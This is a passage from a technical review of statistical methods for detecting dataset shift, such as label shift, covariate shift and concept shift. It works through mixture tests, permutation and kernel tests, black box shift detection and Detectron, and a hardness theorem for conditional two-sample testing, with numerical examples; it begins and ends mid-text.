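Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn the mixture restriction into a statistical test. Their main subject is quantification, which means estimating how common a label is in an unlabelled population. They reduce each case's features to a number g(X), such as a classifier's score, and estimate the target prevalence from three averages of it:

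π = (target average − healthy source average) / (sick source average − healthy source average)

If g(X) is 1 for people with the symptom and 0 for others, the example again gives (0.32 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 20%. This ratio estimator requires only a weak form of label shift. Among cases with the same label, g(X) must have the same distribution in both populations, but the distributions of some features may differ.

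Proposition 14 of the paper states that if this weak condition holds, some mixture of the two source score distributions equals the target score distribution. The null hypothesis of the test is that such a mixture exists. The test has four steps:

1. For each possible prevalence from 0 to 1, mix the sick and healthy source scores in that proportion, and measure the distance between the mixture and the target scores. One suitable measure is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The test statistic T is the smallest distance that any prevalence achieves.
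2. Estimate the target prevalence, and fit smooth curves to the sick and healthy source scores.
3. Use these estimates to simulate many pairs of source and target samples for which the null hypothesis is true, and compute T for each.
4. The p-value is the share of simulations in which T is at least as large as in the real data. (The published algorithm has this inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

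A small p-value is evidence against label shift, but a good fit is not evidence for it, because the mixture can also fit when label shift is false. Vaz and colleagues give an example in which healthy people in the target now score exactly as sick people do, while the scores of the sick have not changed. All target scores then follow the source distribution for the sick, so a mixture with π = 1 fits perfectly.

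A target might contain 600 sick and 400 healthy people, with the symptom present in 80% of each group, perhaps because a harmless infection with the same symptom is going round. Overall, 80% of people have the symptom, which fits label shift with a prevalence of 100%. But the true prevalence is 60%, and the symptom has become four times as common among the healthy.

The same blind spot appears in the simulations that Vaz and colleagues ran to measure the test's power. In one of them, source scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for healthy cases and around 2 for sick ones. Prevalence was 20% in the source and 60% in the target. The researchers kept the average score of sick target cases at 2 and varied the average for healthy ones. When the healthy average was 0, label shift held for the scores, and the test rejected label shift about 5% of the time, as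 intended. Power was high for most other averages but dipped where the scores of healthy target cases resembled those of sick source cases.

Black box shift detection assumes label shift and tests whether class prevalence has changed, so its result cannot be evidence for or against that assumption.

### Can data tell covariate shift from label shift?

Tasche's 2023 paper states that label shift and covariate shift are "impossible to distinguish" from data alone under three assumptions. The first is that no target labels are available. The second is that the samples are so large that the source's joint distribution and the target's feature distribution are known exactly. The third is that any combination of feature and label that occurs in the target can also occur in the source.

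This statement seems to conflict with the mixture test, which can reject label shift under those same assumptions. The statement is correct when the target feature distribution is a mixture of the source's class distributions, as with the 32% symptom share. One joint distribution with those features then satisfies label shift, and another satisfies covariate shift. When the feature distribution is not such a mixture, as with the 90% share, label shift is false but covariate shift remains possible, so the statement does not hold for every target. Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift, but they can never rule out covariate shift or confirm either condition.

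The same paper proposes a check for label shift that needs no target labels, so Tasche evidently thinks unlabelled target data can contradict the condition. The check compares an estimate of prevalence for the whole target with one built up from subgroups. Suppose that half of the source population is young and half is old, and that half of each age group is sick. The symptom occurs in 90% of sick and 10% of healthy young people, and in 70% of sick and 30% of healthy old people. Overall, it occurs in 80% of sick and 20% of healthy people, as before.

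The target population is 80% old, and the symptom occurs in 26% of its young people and 38% of its old people, or 35.6% overall. Applying the ratio estimator to the whole population gives a prevalence of (0.356 − 0.20)/0.60 = 26%. Applying it to each age group separately gives (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 20% for the young and (0.38 − 0.30)/0.40 = 20% for the old, so 20% overall. Under label shift the two methods must agree in large samples, so the gap between 26% and 20% contradicts the label shift assumption.

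*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) says that neither covariate shift nor label shift "can be verified" without target labels. This is consistent with the above, because failing to contradict a condition is not enough to verify it.

### Naming the type of shift from unlabelled medical images

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) claim that their pipeline can identify the type of shift without target labels. It compares unlabelled images from a hospital with a labelled reference set and classifies the difference as a change in prevalence, covariate shift, a mixture of the two, or no shift.

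The pipeline first tests whether anything has changed. One test compares the diagnostic model's outputs on the two sets of images. The other compares summaries of the images produced by a self-supervised encoder, a neural network trained without diagnostic labels. The tests are sensitive to different changes. When the researchers altered the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, the comparison of outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes, while the tests using self-supervised encoders detected 85% on average with 250 images.

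If either test finds a change, the pipeline estimates the new prevalence by a method that assumes label shift. It then resamples the reference set to match that prevalence and compares the image summaries again. The pipeline attributes the shift to prevalence if the difference is no longer significant, and otherwise reports covariate shift. In the latter case, it also reports a change in prevalence if the model's outputs differed before the resampling but not after it.

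Roschewitz and colleagues evaluated the pipeline on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created shifts by resampling images according to diagnosis, sex, scanner or the dataset of origin, and repeated each experiment 200 times. The pipeline correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 target images and 95% with 1,000. It correctly identified 89% of scanner or dataset changes with 500 images, or, for mammograms, with 250 four-image examinations. It correctly identified 85% of mixed shifts with 1,000 images, though the average for chest X-rays from one of the datasets was about 75%.

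The second comparison of images is in effect a mixture test, which checks whether changing the proportions of the source classes can account for the target images. Any remaining difference is evidence that P(X | Y) has changed, and so counts against label shift. It does not show that P(Y | X) has stayed the same, which the paper's definition of covariate shift requires. The paper also defines label shift as keeping P(Y | X) the same, but adjusting for prevalence in this way is valid only if P(X | Y) is the same.

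*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) more accurately calls this kind of change "conditional shift", meaning a change in P(X | Y). An example is a disease that looks different on different scanners or in different populations.

The name matters because it can lead an analyst to choose the wrong correction. Suppose the symptom in the source table is a cloudy area on an X-ray, and a new scanner makes every image cloudier. Half of the patients are still sick, but 95% of the sick and 85% of the healthy now have a cloudy image. The overall share of cloudy images is 90%, which no change in prevalence can explain, so by the pipeline's reasoning this is covariate shift. But only 53% of patients with a cloudy image are now sick, compared with 80% in the source. An analyst who reweighted the source data to correct for covariate shift would still be using the 80% figure. The remedies that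 Roschewitz and colleagues suggest, such as adjusting the new images to look like the old ones, are better suited to this kind of change.

Covariate shift may have held in some of the experiments. If an image shows which scanner produced it, changing how often each scanner in the reference set is used changes the mix of images but not the chance of disease given the image. The pipeline's accuracy in such experiments cannot be used to predict its accuracy when a hospital buys a scanner that is not in the reference set.

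The experiments also left out shifts that do not affect the images, such as a change in the criteria for diagnosing pneumonia. That change may raise the model's error rate, even though the pipeline would correctly find no difference between the images.

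## Testing whether the features or the labels have the same distribution

An analyst tests a concept shift condition with a two-sample test, which checks whether samples of the features, or of the labels, from the two populations could have come from the same distribution. Unlike the earlier prevalence example, which treated the source prevalence as known, the test allows for chance variation in both samples.

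### The permutation test

Suppose a hospital has temperatures for five source patients and three target patients:

- Source: 36.6, 36.8, 36.9, 37.1 and 37.4 °C
- Target: 37.3, 38.0 and 38.4 °C

The target patients are 0.94 degrees warmer on average. A permutation test shows how unusual that difference would be if the populations were the same:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a statistic that measures how far apart two samples are. Here it is the absolute difference between their means.
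2. Compute the statistic for the real samples, which gives 0.94.
3. Pool the eight temperatures and list every way of picking three of them as the target sample. There are 56.
4. Compute the statistic for each of the 56 selections.
5. The p-value is the share of selections, including the real one, with a statistic at least as large as 0.94.

Only one other selection qualifies, the one that swaps 37.3 for 37.4, so the p-value is 2/56, or 0.036.

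The calculation is valid for any distribution of temperatures, normal or not. If the null hypothesis is true, all eight temperatures come from the same distribution, so each of the 56 selections was equally likely to be the real one, and the chance that the real one is among the two most extreme is 2/56. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that, for any statistic and any sample size, the p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. A badly chosen statistic reduces the power of the test but does not affect this guarantee.

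With so few patients, the test's size is below 5%. Rejecting for the two most extreme selections gives a size of 3.6%, and adding the third would give 5.4%. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) notes that randomising at the boundary makes the size exact. Here, the analyst would always reject for the two most extreme selections and reject for the third with probability 0.8, which gives a size of 2.8/56, or exactly 5%.

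Larger samples have too many selections to list, so analysts draw a random set of them, say 999. The p-value is then (1 + k)/(1 + 999), where k is the number of random selections with a statistic at least as large as the real selection's. The added 1 stands for the real selection. Without it, the p-value could be zero even when the null hypothesis is true. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Phipson and Smyth with pointing out in 2010 that leaving out the 1 can make a test reject far too often.

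The guarantee requires the two distributions to be identical, not just to have equal means. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) develops a modified test for comparing only means or other parameters. The ordinary test suits the concept shift conditions because they require the whole distribution to be the same. However, a rejection does not prove that the means differ, since the spread may have changed instead.

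### Comparing class proportions

When labels are categories, their distribution is just the proportion of cases in each class. A chi-squared test compares the observed counts with the counts expected if both populations had the same proportions. Suppose doctors have classified 1,000 source patients and 50 target patients:

| | Healthy | Mildly ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, observed | 600 | 300 | 100 |
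| Target, observed | 22 | 18 | 10 |
| Target, expected | 29.6 | 15.1 | 5.2 |

The expected counts come from pooling the samples. Of all 1,050 patients, 110 are severely ill, so a group of 50 should contain about 5.2 of them. For each of the six observed counts, the analyst squares its difference from the expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results to get 7.2. With three classes and two samples, this gives a p-value of 0.028, which is evidence that the label distributions differ. Most of the total comes from the excess of severely ill patients in the target.

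The chi-squared test's p-value is approximate, and the approximation can be poor when expected counts are small. With two classes, analysts can instead use Fisher's exact test, which is in effect a permutation test on the four counts. *Hypothesis testing at the extremes* (2014) notes that this kind of test can be conservative in small samples, meaning that it rejects a true null hypothesis much less often than the intended 5% of the time. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 source patients are ill and the target sample has ten patients. The test rejects only if at least five of the ten are ill, which happens about 3% of the time when the prevalences are equal. It cannot detect a fall in prevalence, because even a target sample with no ill patients has a p-value above 0.2.

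### Three tests for features

Features are harder to compare because there are usually many of them, and they may change together in ways that no single feature reveals.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common choice for one numerical feature. It compares the shares of source and target cases at or below each possible value, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the temperature example, 80% of source patients and none of the target patients are at or below 37.1 °C, so the statistic is 0.8. Eight of the 56 selections have a gap at least that large, so the p-value is 0.14, compared with 0.036 for the difference in means. The KS test is less sensitive than the difference in means to a general rise in temperature, but with enough data it can detect any change in the distribution, including one that leaves the mean the same.

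With several features, analysts can run a KS test on each, but testing 20 independent features at the 5% level would produce at least one false rejection 64% of the time when none of them has shifted. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% level by the number of features, which also reduces power. With greyscale images of 784 pixels, at least one pixel must have a p-value below 0.000064 for the test to detect a shift. For a simple comparison of means, detecting a given change in one pixel with 80% power then takes about three times as many cases as it would if that pixel were the only feature.

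Testing each variable separately also misses changes in how variables relate to each other, as with the earlier populations where Y = X and Y = 1 − X. For example, half the patients in each population might have a fever and half a cough, but source patients have both symptoms or neither, while every target patient has exactly one. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, found this problem in artificial data streams where the relation between features and label changed but the distribution of the features stayed the same. Their tests covered both the features and the label. Separate KS tests detected none of the changes in two of the five families of streams, while tests that combined the variables detected every change in all five.

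One test that combines variables is the kernel two-sample test, whose statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel k is a formula for the similarity of two cases. A common one is exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between the cases and σ sets how quickly similarity declines with distance. The squared statistic compares average similarities within and between the samples:

MMD² = mean k(source, source) + mean k(target, target) − 2 × mean k(source, target)

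In the fever and cough example, let each symptom be 0 or 1, and let σ = 1. Two patients from the same population either have the same symptoms, with similarity 1, or differ in both, with similarity exp(−2) = 0.14. Their average similarity is 0.57. A source patient and a target patient always differ in exactly one symptom, so their similarity is exp(−1) = 0.37. The squared MMD is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40. With this kernel, the population value is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A permutation test gives the p-value for real samples.

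The kernel test also loses power when the data have many features. Suppose the records also contain 100 yes-or-no features that are as random as coin flips in both populations. These add about 50, give or take 5, to the squared distance between two patients, while the two symptoms that matter add only 0, 1 or 2. The test can still detect the change, but it needs many more patients. Lipton and colleagues, citing theory and experiments by Ramdas and others, describe two-sample tests in high dimensions as exponentially harder.

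In the classifier two-sample test, the analyst marks each case as source or target, trains a classifier on half of the data to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are the same and the held-out half contains equal numbers from each population, the expected accuracy is 50%. Significantly higher accuracy is evidence of a change. The test can detect any difference that the classifier learns, and the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target show what has changed.

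The classifier test's weakness is that it uses up target cases for training. If 20 target cases are split evenly, the classifier learns from only ten and is tested on the other ten. If the analyst adds ten source cases to the test set, the classifier must sort at least 15 of the 20 correctly to detect a shift. With 1,000 held-out cases from each population, an accuracy just above 52% is enough. High dimension makes the problem worse because the classifier can fit more chance differences between the samples.

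### Black box shift detection

Analysts can avoid high-dimensional comparisons by reducing the features to a few numbers, and Lipton and colleagues suggested using the prediction model's own outputs. Their method, black box shift detection, runs the classifier on unlabelled cases from the two populations and tests whether its outputs have the same distribution in both. It requires no knowledge of how the classifier works.

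Their Proposition 4 makes three assumptions. Label shift holds, every class in the target also occurs in the source, and the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. The confusion matrix records how often the classifier gives each output to cases of each true class. With two classes, it is invertible if both classes occur and the classifier predicts "sick" at different rates for sick and healthy people. The proposition states that, under these assumptions,

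P(Y | A = 1) = P(Y | A = 0) if and only if P(f(X) | A = 1) = P(f(X) | A = 0)

The earlier rule that classifies people with the symptom as sick shows why. Under label shift, it classifies a share 0.20 + 0.60π of the target as sick, where π is the target prevalence. This equals the source share of 50% only if π is 50%. If the rule had classified half of the sick and half of the healthy as sick, the share would be 50% at any prevalence, so the outputs would contain no information about π.

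Without the label shift assumption, the proposition fails in both directions. In the earlier table of four targets, the target with concept shift in the labels has the same prevalence as the source, 50%, but the rule classifies only 40% of people as sick, so the test would detect a change in outputs. In the target with concept shift in the features, the rule classifies 50% as sick, as in the source, but prevalence has fallen to 40%, so the test would miss the change in the labels.

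Black box shift detection therefore cannot show whether concept shift in the labels is a sound basis for borrowing data. That condition is useful when P(X | Y) may have changed, and label shift rules out such a change.

Without assuming label shift, an analyst can still use the method to test the features. Proposition 5 of the same paper states that identical feature distributions produce identical output distributions, so a difference in outputs is evidence that the feature distributions differ. Matching outputs do not show that the feature distributions are the same, because different feature distributions can produce the same outputs.

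Lipton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing some of the images of the digit 5. With half of these removed, a test comparing classifier outputs had more power than a kernel test on the raw images and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels. Training the classifier for longer increased the power.

A classifier's outputs may miss changes in features that matter little to its predictions, as when Roschewitz and colleagues varied the share of women among X-ray patients. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) instead used information from a neural network's inner layers. Their method detected changes such as image corruption better than comparisons of outputs did, often by a wide margin. They expected no significant improvement for label shift, because the outputs already summarise what the network has learned about the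 label, and they found none.

### How often the tests detect changes in images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many of these methods on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered the target images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating and shifting images, making adversarial changes to fool a classifier, and removing images of one class. Most changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data and tested at the 5% level.

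The table gives the share of all these changes that each method detected, by the number of unlabelled target images. The kernel tests were too slow to run on 10,000 images. The autoencoder in the table, a neural network that compresses images, was untrained.

| Method | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on classifier outputs | 19% | 47% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 26% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
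| Kernel test on autoencoder features | 20% | 40% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Kernel test on raw pixels | 14% | 22% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 11% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Comparing classifier outputs worked best overall, even though many of the changes were not label shifts. Reducing each image to fewer numbers helped most when the target sample was small. The classifier two-sample test did badly with 100 images or fewer.

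These averages depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose. With 50 target images, KS tests on classifier outputs detected 78% of large changes, 39% of medium ones and 14% of small ones. Removing images of one class was among the hardest changes to detect, with average detection rates of 7% for 100 images and 40% for 1,000. A third of those experiments removed the class entirely, so with 100 images the test can have detected at most about a fifth of the complete removals. Complete removal would have been easy to detect with true labels. If the class were as common as before, a labelled sample of 100 would contain about ten images of it on average, and the chance of finding none would be below 0.003%.

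In 2026, Pullu and colleagues reproduced the results for three of the methods that do not use classifier outputs. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by three to five percentage points on average. In their experiments with 1,000 target images, all three methods detected every combined change to the images and class proportions on MNIST, but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10.

A test can reject even when the change is harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between MNIST's own training and test images, mainly in how people had written the digit 6, but judged it harmless to the classifier.

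The size guarantee also doesn't protect against unrepresentative samples. Pullu and colleagues also used 137.5 million rows of data from the online retailer Trendyol, adding artificial changes to the later rows. They compared the first rows of each block with the first rows of a reference table, instead of drawing rows at random. Separate KS tests rejected in every block, including those without artificial changes, mostly because of columns of ID numbers. An ordinary kernel test with permutation p-values rejected in 98% of the unaltered blocks. Pullu and colleagues caution that these blocks may differ naturally, so the rejections may not all be errors. But tests that reject in almost every block can't be used to find the changes of interest.

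### Very small samples of unlabelled cases

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed a test called Detectron for samples of as few as ten target cases. It relies on the idea that source data leave a model's predictions less constrained on unfamiliar cases. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on source data but to disagree with it on the unlabelled target sample. Agreement on the source takes priority.
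2. Record the share of target cases on which at least one new classifier disagrees with the model.
3. Repeat the procedure 100 times with fresh source samples of the same size in place of the target sample.
4. Reject if the disagreement on the target exceeds the 95th percentile of the disagreement on the source samples.

A second version uses the uncertainty of the combined predictions instead of the disagreement rate. Each version uses every target case for both training and testing, and the comparison with source samples accounts for the resulting overfitting.

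The researchers tested Detectron on three real changes. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs, collected through a slightly different process from CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and the heart disease data contain patient records from several countries. The table gives detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 target cases, each estimated from 100 samples. The Detectron row shows the uncertainty-based version.

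| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 13%, 22%, 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% | 15%, 51%, 98% |
| Kernel test with a learned kernel | 24%, 10%, 5% | 42%, 62%, 69% | 9%, 12%, 27% |
| Detectron | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |

Detectron had the highest power of these methods throughout, but with ten cases it missed about two thirds of the changes on CIFAR-10.1 and more than half on the heart disease data.

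Despite its name, the test assumes covariate shift and does not check that assumption. Ginsberg and colleagues say that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that unlabelled data can identify, but label shift can change the features too. Detectron is also designed specifically to detect changes that may harm the model. It may not reject when the features have changed in a way the model handles well, so a non-rejection is poor evidence that the features have the same distribution.

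*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a different training objective for Detectron's disagreeing classifiers, which differs from the original only when there are more than two classes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces Detectron's retraining step with random draws from a model trained in advance, so a hospital can monitor its patients without keeping the training data. This method aims to ignore harmless changes, which reduces false alarms but makes it unsuitable for checking whether P(X) is the same.

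*LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original null hypothesis that the two distributions are identical. The method learns several scores for how unusual a case is, such as its distance from the average case or from its nearest neighbours, from source data alone. It then tests whether the target cases have unusual scores on average, using permutations of the target sample and some held-out source cases.

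With 100 source images and four adversarially altered CIFAR-10 photographs as the target sample, LOTTERY detected the change 97% of the time, compared with 52% for the best kernel test and 7% for a classifier test. On artificial data with 50 target cases, LOTTERY's power rose from 8% with 100 source cases to 73% with 1,000, while the best competing test stayed below 20%. A large source sample can therefore partly make up for a small target sample, if the method uses it to learn what to test for. Tian and colleagues did not compare LOTTERY with Detectron, so these results do not show which is better for very small samples.

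### Few labels, many features

Analysts may have features for many target examples but labels for only a few. A hospital might have records for 5,000 target patients but know the diagnoses of only 50. It can use all 5,000 records to test whether the features have the same distribution, but only the 50 diagnoses to compare class proportions directly.

Suppose half of the source population has a symptom. With 50 target patients, a test has 80% power to detect a rise only if the target share is about 69% or more. With 5,000, a share of 52% is enough. If the larger test does not reject, the hospital can rule out all but small changes in how common the symptom is. A test on the same 5,000 records would be less able to detect changes in a more complicated set of features, because those features could change in many more ways.

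If half of the source population is also ill, the corresponding figure for a rise in prevalence remains 69%, because only 50 patients have diagnoses. The hospital could apply black box shift detection to all 5,000 records, but this would test prevalence only if label shift held.

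## Testing whether a conditional distribution is the same

Covariate shift and label shift each require a conditional distribution to be the same in both populations. With labelled pairs, a test for covariate shift compares the outcomes of people from the two populations who have the same features, and a test for label shift compares the features of people who have the same outcome.

Suppose a hospital's labelled target sample includes six patients with the symptom from the earlier source table. In the source population, 80% of people with the symptom are sick, and the source sample is large enough to treat that rate as known. The true rate in the target population is 50%, so the covariate shift assumption is false. The table shows how likely each result is under the two rates.

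| Number sick, out of six | 0–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the rate is 80% | 1.7% | 8.2% | 24.6% | 39.3% | 26.2% |
| If the rate is 50% | 34.4% | 31.3% | 23.4% | 9.4% | 1.6% |

An analyst who suspects that the rate has fallen can reject covariate shift if two or fewer of the six are sick. This one-sided test has a size of 1.7% and a power of 34%, so it misses the fall from 80% to 50% about two times in three. Rejecting at three as well would raise the power to 66% but also the size to 9.9%, well above the usual 5%. With 20 such patients, rejecting at twelve or fewer gives a size of 3.2% and a power of 87%. If half of the target population has the symptom, finding 20 of them takes about 40 labelled patients.

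### Permuting within groups

A permutation test can compare the populations without treating the source rate as known. The ordinary version shuffles population membership among all cases, so it may reject label shift just because prevalence has changed, which label shift allows. The stratified version shuffles membership only among cases with the same label.

Suppose doctors have recorded the temperatures of seven sick patients and eight healthy ones, and two patients in each group are from the target. In each group, the two target patients are the warmest. There are 21 ways to pick two of the seven sick patients and 28 ways to pick two of the eight healthy ones, so there are 588 combinations. If the statistic is the target's excess in mean temperature, summed over the two groups, no other combination gives a value as large as the real one, so the p-value is 1/588, or 0.0017.

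This calculation is exact for the same reason as the ordinary permutation test. Under label shift, the temperatures within each group come from one distribution. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the guarantee on size also holds for any kind of features when the labels are categorical, if the analyst chooses the statistic using separate data. Power depends on the statistic and on the number of target cases in each class.

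When the features take only a few values, the same method gives an exact test of covariate shift. The analyst shuffles source and target membership among patients with the symptom and, separately, among those without it. This becomes useless as features are added, because a target patient who shares a group with no source patient contributes nothing to the test, and twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million groups. A single truly continuous feature causes the same problem, since no two patients have the same value.

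### The hardness theorem

Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, proved that this difficulty affects every possible test, not just permutation tests. Their theorem concerns two independent samples of any fixed sizes, each made up of independent draws from its population. It covers all pairs of populations that meet two conditions:

- In each population, the features and labels are jointly continuous, meaning that they have a joint probability density.
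- The features have the same support in both populations, so that any range of values that can occur in one can occur in the other.

By the theorem, if a test rejects with probability at most α for every such pair with the same P(Y | X), it also rejects with probability at most α for every such pair with different P(Y | X).

At the 5% level, such a test detects a violation of covariate shift at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random without looking at the data. This is true for any sample size, even when all values are known to lie within some fixed range. Tests of whether P(X) is the same do not have this problem, since permutation tests are valid for all distributions and have power against many alternatives.

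To see why, suppose that 80% of source patients and 50% of target patients are ill at every temperature, so covariate shift is false. In a second pair of populations, the temperature scale is divided into extremely narrow stripes, alternately red and blue. Everyone in a red stripe is ill, and everyone in a blue stripe is healthy. Around any temperature, 80% of source patients and 50% of target patients are in red stripes. Covariate shift holds for this pair, because the same rule links temperature to illness in source and target. Yet its data look just like data from the first pair unless the analyst knows where the stripes are.

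A valid test rejects for the striped populations at most 5% of the time, however narrow the stripes. A test that used the tenth decimal place of each temperature might detect stripes of that width, but not stripes a thousand times narrower. As the stripes narrow, any test's probability of rejecting for the striped populations approaches its probability of rejecting for the original pair, because averaging over the stripes becomes equivalent to ignoring them. A valid test therefore also rejects for the original pair at most 5% of the time.

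Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that the result applies whenever the features are continuous, but their theorem also requires a continuous label, which excludes a yes-or-no diagnosis. The striped example covers this case because its labels are binary. It also works when the chance of illness varies with temperature, if the mix of red and blue around each temperature varies to match that chance.

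The published proof instead uses a result about conditional independence. Shah and Peters showed in 2020 that no valid test of conditional independence has power against any alternative when the variables are continuous. Covariate shift is a conditional independence statement, Y ⊥ A | X, but their theorem assumes that each case's population is random, whereas here the analyst fixes the number of cases from each population. Lee and colleagues extend the result to fixed sample sizes by contradiction. If a powerful two-sample test existed, an analyst could draw a very large sample with random membership and apply the test to the first n₁ source cases and the first n₂ target cases. The large sample would almost certainly contain enough of each, so this procedure would be a powerful test of conditional independence, which Shah and Peters proved impossible.

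When the features are continuous and the label is yes-or-no, as in many diagnostic models, label shift therefore has an exact test that can have power because the label is discrete, while covariate shift has none without further assumptions. If the label is continuous, such as the length of a hospital stay, the theorem also applies to label shift, with X and Y exchanged. An analyst can group the stays into ranges and permute within each, as Maia Polo and colleagues suggest, but the test is then only approximate. Among patients who stay six to ten days, those in the target may tend to stay closer to ten, and their features may differ for that reason alone.

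### Assumptions that restore power

A test can have power if its users rule out populations like the striped ones. In those populations, the chance of illness jumps between 0 and 100% from one stripe to the next, and the density ratio of the features, target to source, jumps between 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. Assuming that either quantity varies smoothly rules them out. Three families of tests do so in different ways.

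**Conditional independence tests.** Many of these tests use regression to remove the influence of the features. For the generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters proposed, the analyst predicts the label from the features and, separately, predicts population membership from the features. Each case then contributes the product of its two prediction errors:

R = (Y − E[Y | X]) · (A − E[A | X])

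If Y is independent of A given X, these products average zero. Suppose 100 source patients and 100 target patients all have the symptom, and 80 of the source patients and 50 of the target patients are sick. The pooled rate is 65%, and half the patients are from the source. A sick source patient contributes 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, and a healthy one contributes −0.65 × 0.5 = −0.325. The target patients' products have the opposite signs. The average over all 200 patients is 0.075, which is 4.7 standard errors from zero.

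The method assumes the regressions are accurate. It can miss changes that leave the average product at zero, such as a rise in illness at some temperatures that offsets a fall at others, or a change only in the spread of a continuous outcome.

The theory behind such a test assumes random membership, so applying it to samples of fixed size needs some care. Lee and colleagues' general solution is to draw random group sizes slightly smaller than the real ones and discard the surplus cases. The loss is negligible in large samples, but with 1,000 source and 50 target cases, and the setting from their experiments, the analyst would keep only about 39 of the 50 target cases on average. They show that the generalised covariance measure does not need this step in large samples, at least when the two regression functions are known.

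**Reweighting by the density ratio.** If covariate shift holds, reweighting the source cases to match the target's mix of features turns the source's joint distribution into the target's. An analyst can therefore reweight the source and apply an ordinary two-sample test to the feature-label pairs. Half of the people in the earlier source table have the symptom. If 80% of the target population has it, people with the symptom get a weight of 1.6 and everyone else gets 0.4. The reweighted source then matches the covariate shift column in the table of four targets. If its proportions differ significantly from those among the labelled target pairs, that is evidence against covariate shift.

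With many features, the analyst has to estimate the density ratio, and errors in the estimate can make the test reject even when covariate shift holds. The ratio can be estimated from features without labels, so a hospital with many unlabelled target records can use those and save its labelled cases for the comparison.

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, developed a test of this kind that compares ranks. It is easiest to follow when the features have the same distribution in both populations:

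1. Use separate data to estimate a score for each case, P(y | x, A = 1) / P(y | x, A = 0), which is high if the outcome is more typical of the source.
2. Compare each target case with its own batch of source cases, and record its rank among their scores as a number U between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random.
3. Test whether the average of U over the target cases is below 0.5.

If P(Y | X) is the same in both populations, a target case is equally likely to have any rank, so U averages 0.5. Among patients with the symptom, the score is 0.80/0.50 = 1.6 for the sick and 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 for the healthy. A healthy target patient ranks in the lowest fifth of source patients, with an average U of 0.1, and a sick one ranks in the top four fifths, with an average of 0.6. Half of these target patients are sick, so U averages 0.35. Separate batches make the ranks independent but use many source cases,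 which are usually plentiful. When the features differ between the populations, Hu and Lei weight the source cases by the density ratio before computing the ranks.

Reweighting is inefficient when the populations are very different, because a few source cases then carry most of the weight. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) uses the mean squared weight, K², to measure the loss of efficiency. If the weights are unrelated to the quantity of interest, n weighted cases are about as informative as n/K² unweighted ones. In the symptom example, K² is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36, so 1,000 source cases are about as informative as 735 unweighted ones.

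Kernel smoothing compares each target case with source cases that have similar features, giving more weight to closer ones. A patient with a temperature of 38.2 °C might be compared mainly with patients between 38.0 and 38.4 °C, assuming that the chance of illness barely changes within that range. Yan, Li and Zhang developed tests of this kind that do not need the density ratio. These tests become less reliable as features are added, because near neighbours become rare. If ten independent features are spread evenly over their ranges, a window covering a tenth of each range contains one case in ten billion. Analysts then have to widen the windows, and a difference between the populations may only reflect differences in the features within a window.

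### Size and power in simulations

Lee and colleagues compared tests from all three families on artificial data with ten features. In one scenario, the outcome was a weighted sum of four features plus noise, and half of the noise values fell between about −0.8 and 0.8. To violate the covariate shift assumption, they made outcomes in one population 0.5 higher for the same features. They repeated each experiment 500 times and aimed for a false positive rate of 5%.

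In one version of the scenario, four features differed by one standard deviation between the populations, and the density ratio had no upper limit. In the other, the researchers restricted every feature to values between −0.5 and 0.5, which made the populations more alike and limited the ratio. The table gives the size and then the power for each version and sample size.

| Test | Large feature difference, 200 cases | Large feature difference, 2,000 cases | Small feature difference, 200 cases | Small feature difference, 2,000 cases |
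|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised covariance measure | 4%, 14% | 4%, 70% | 5%, 36% | 6%, 93% |
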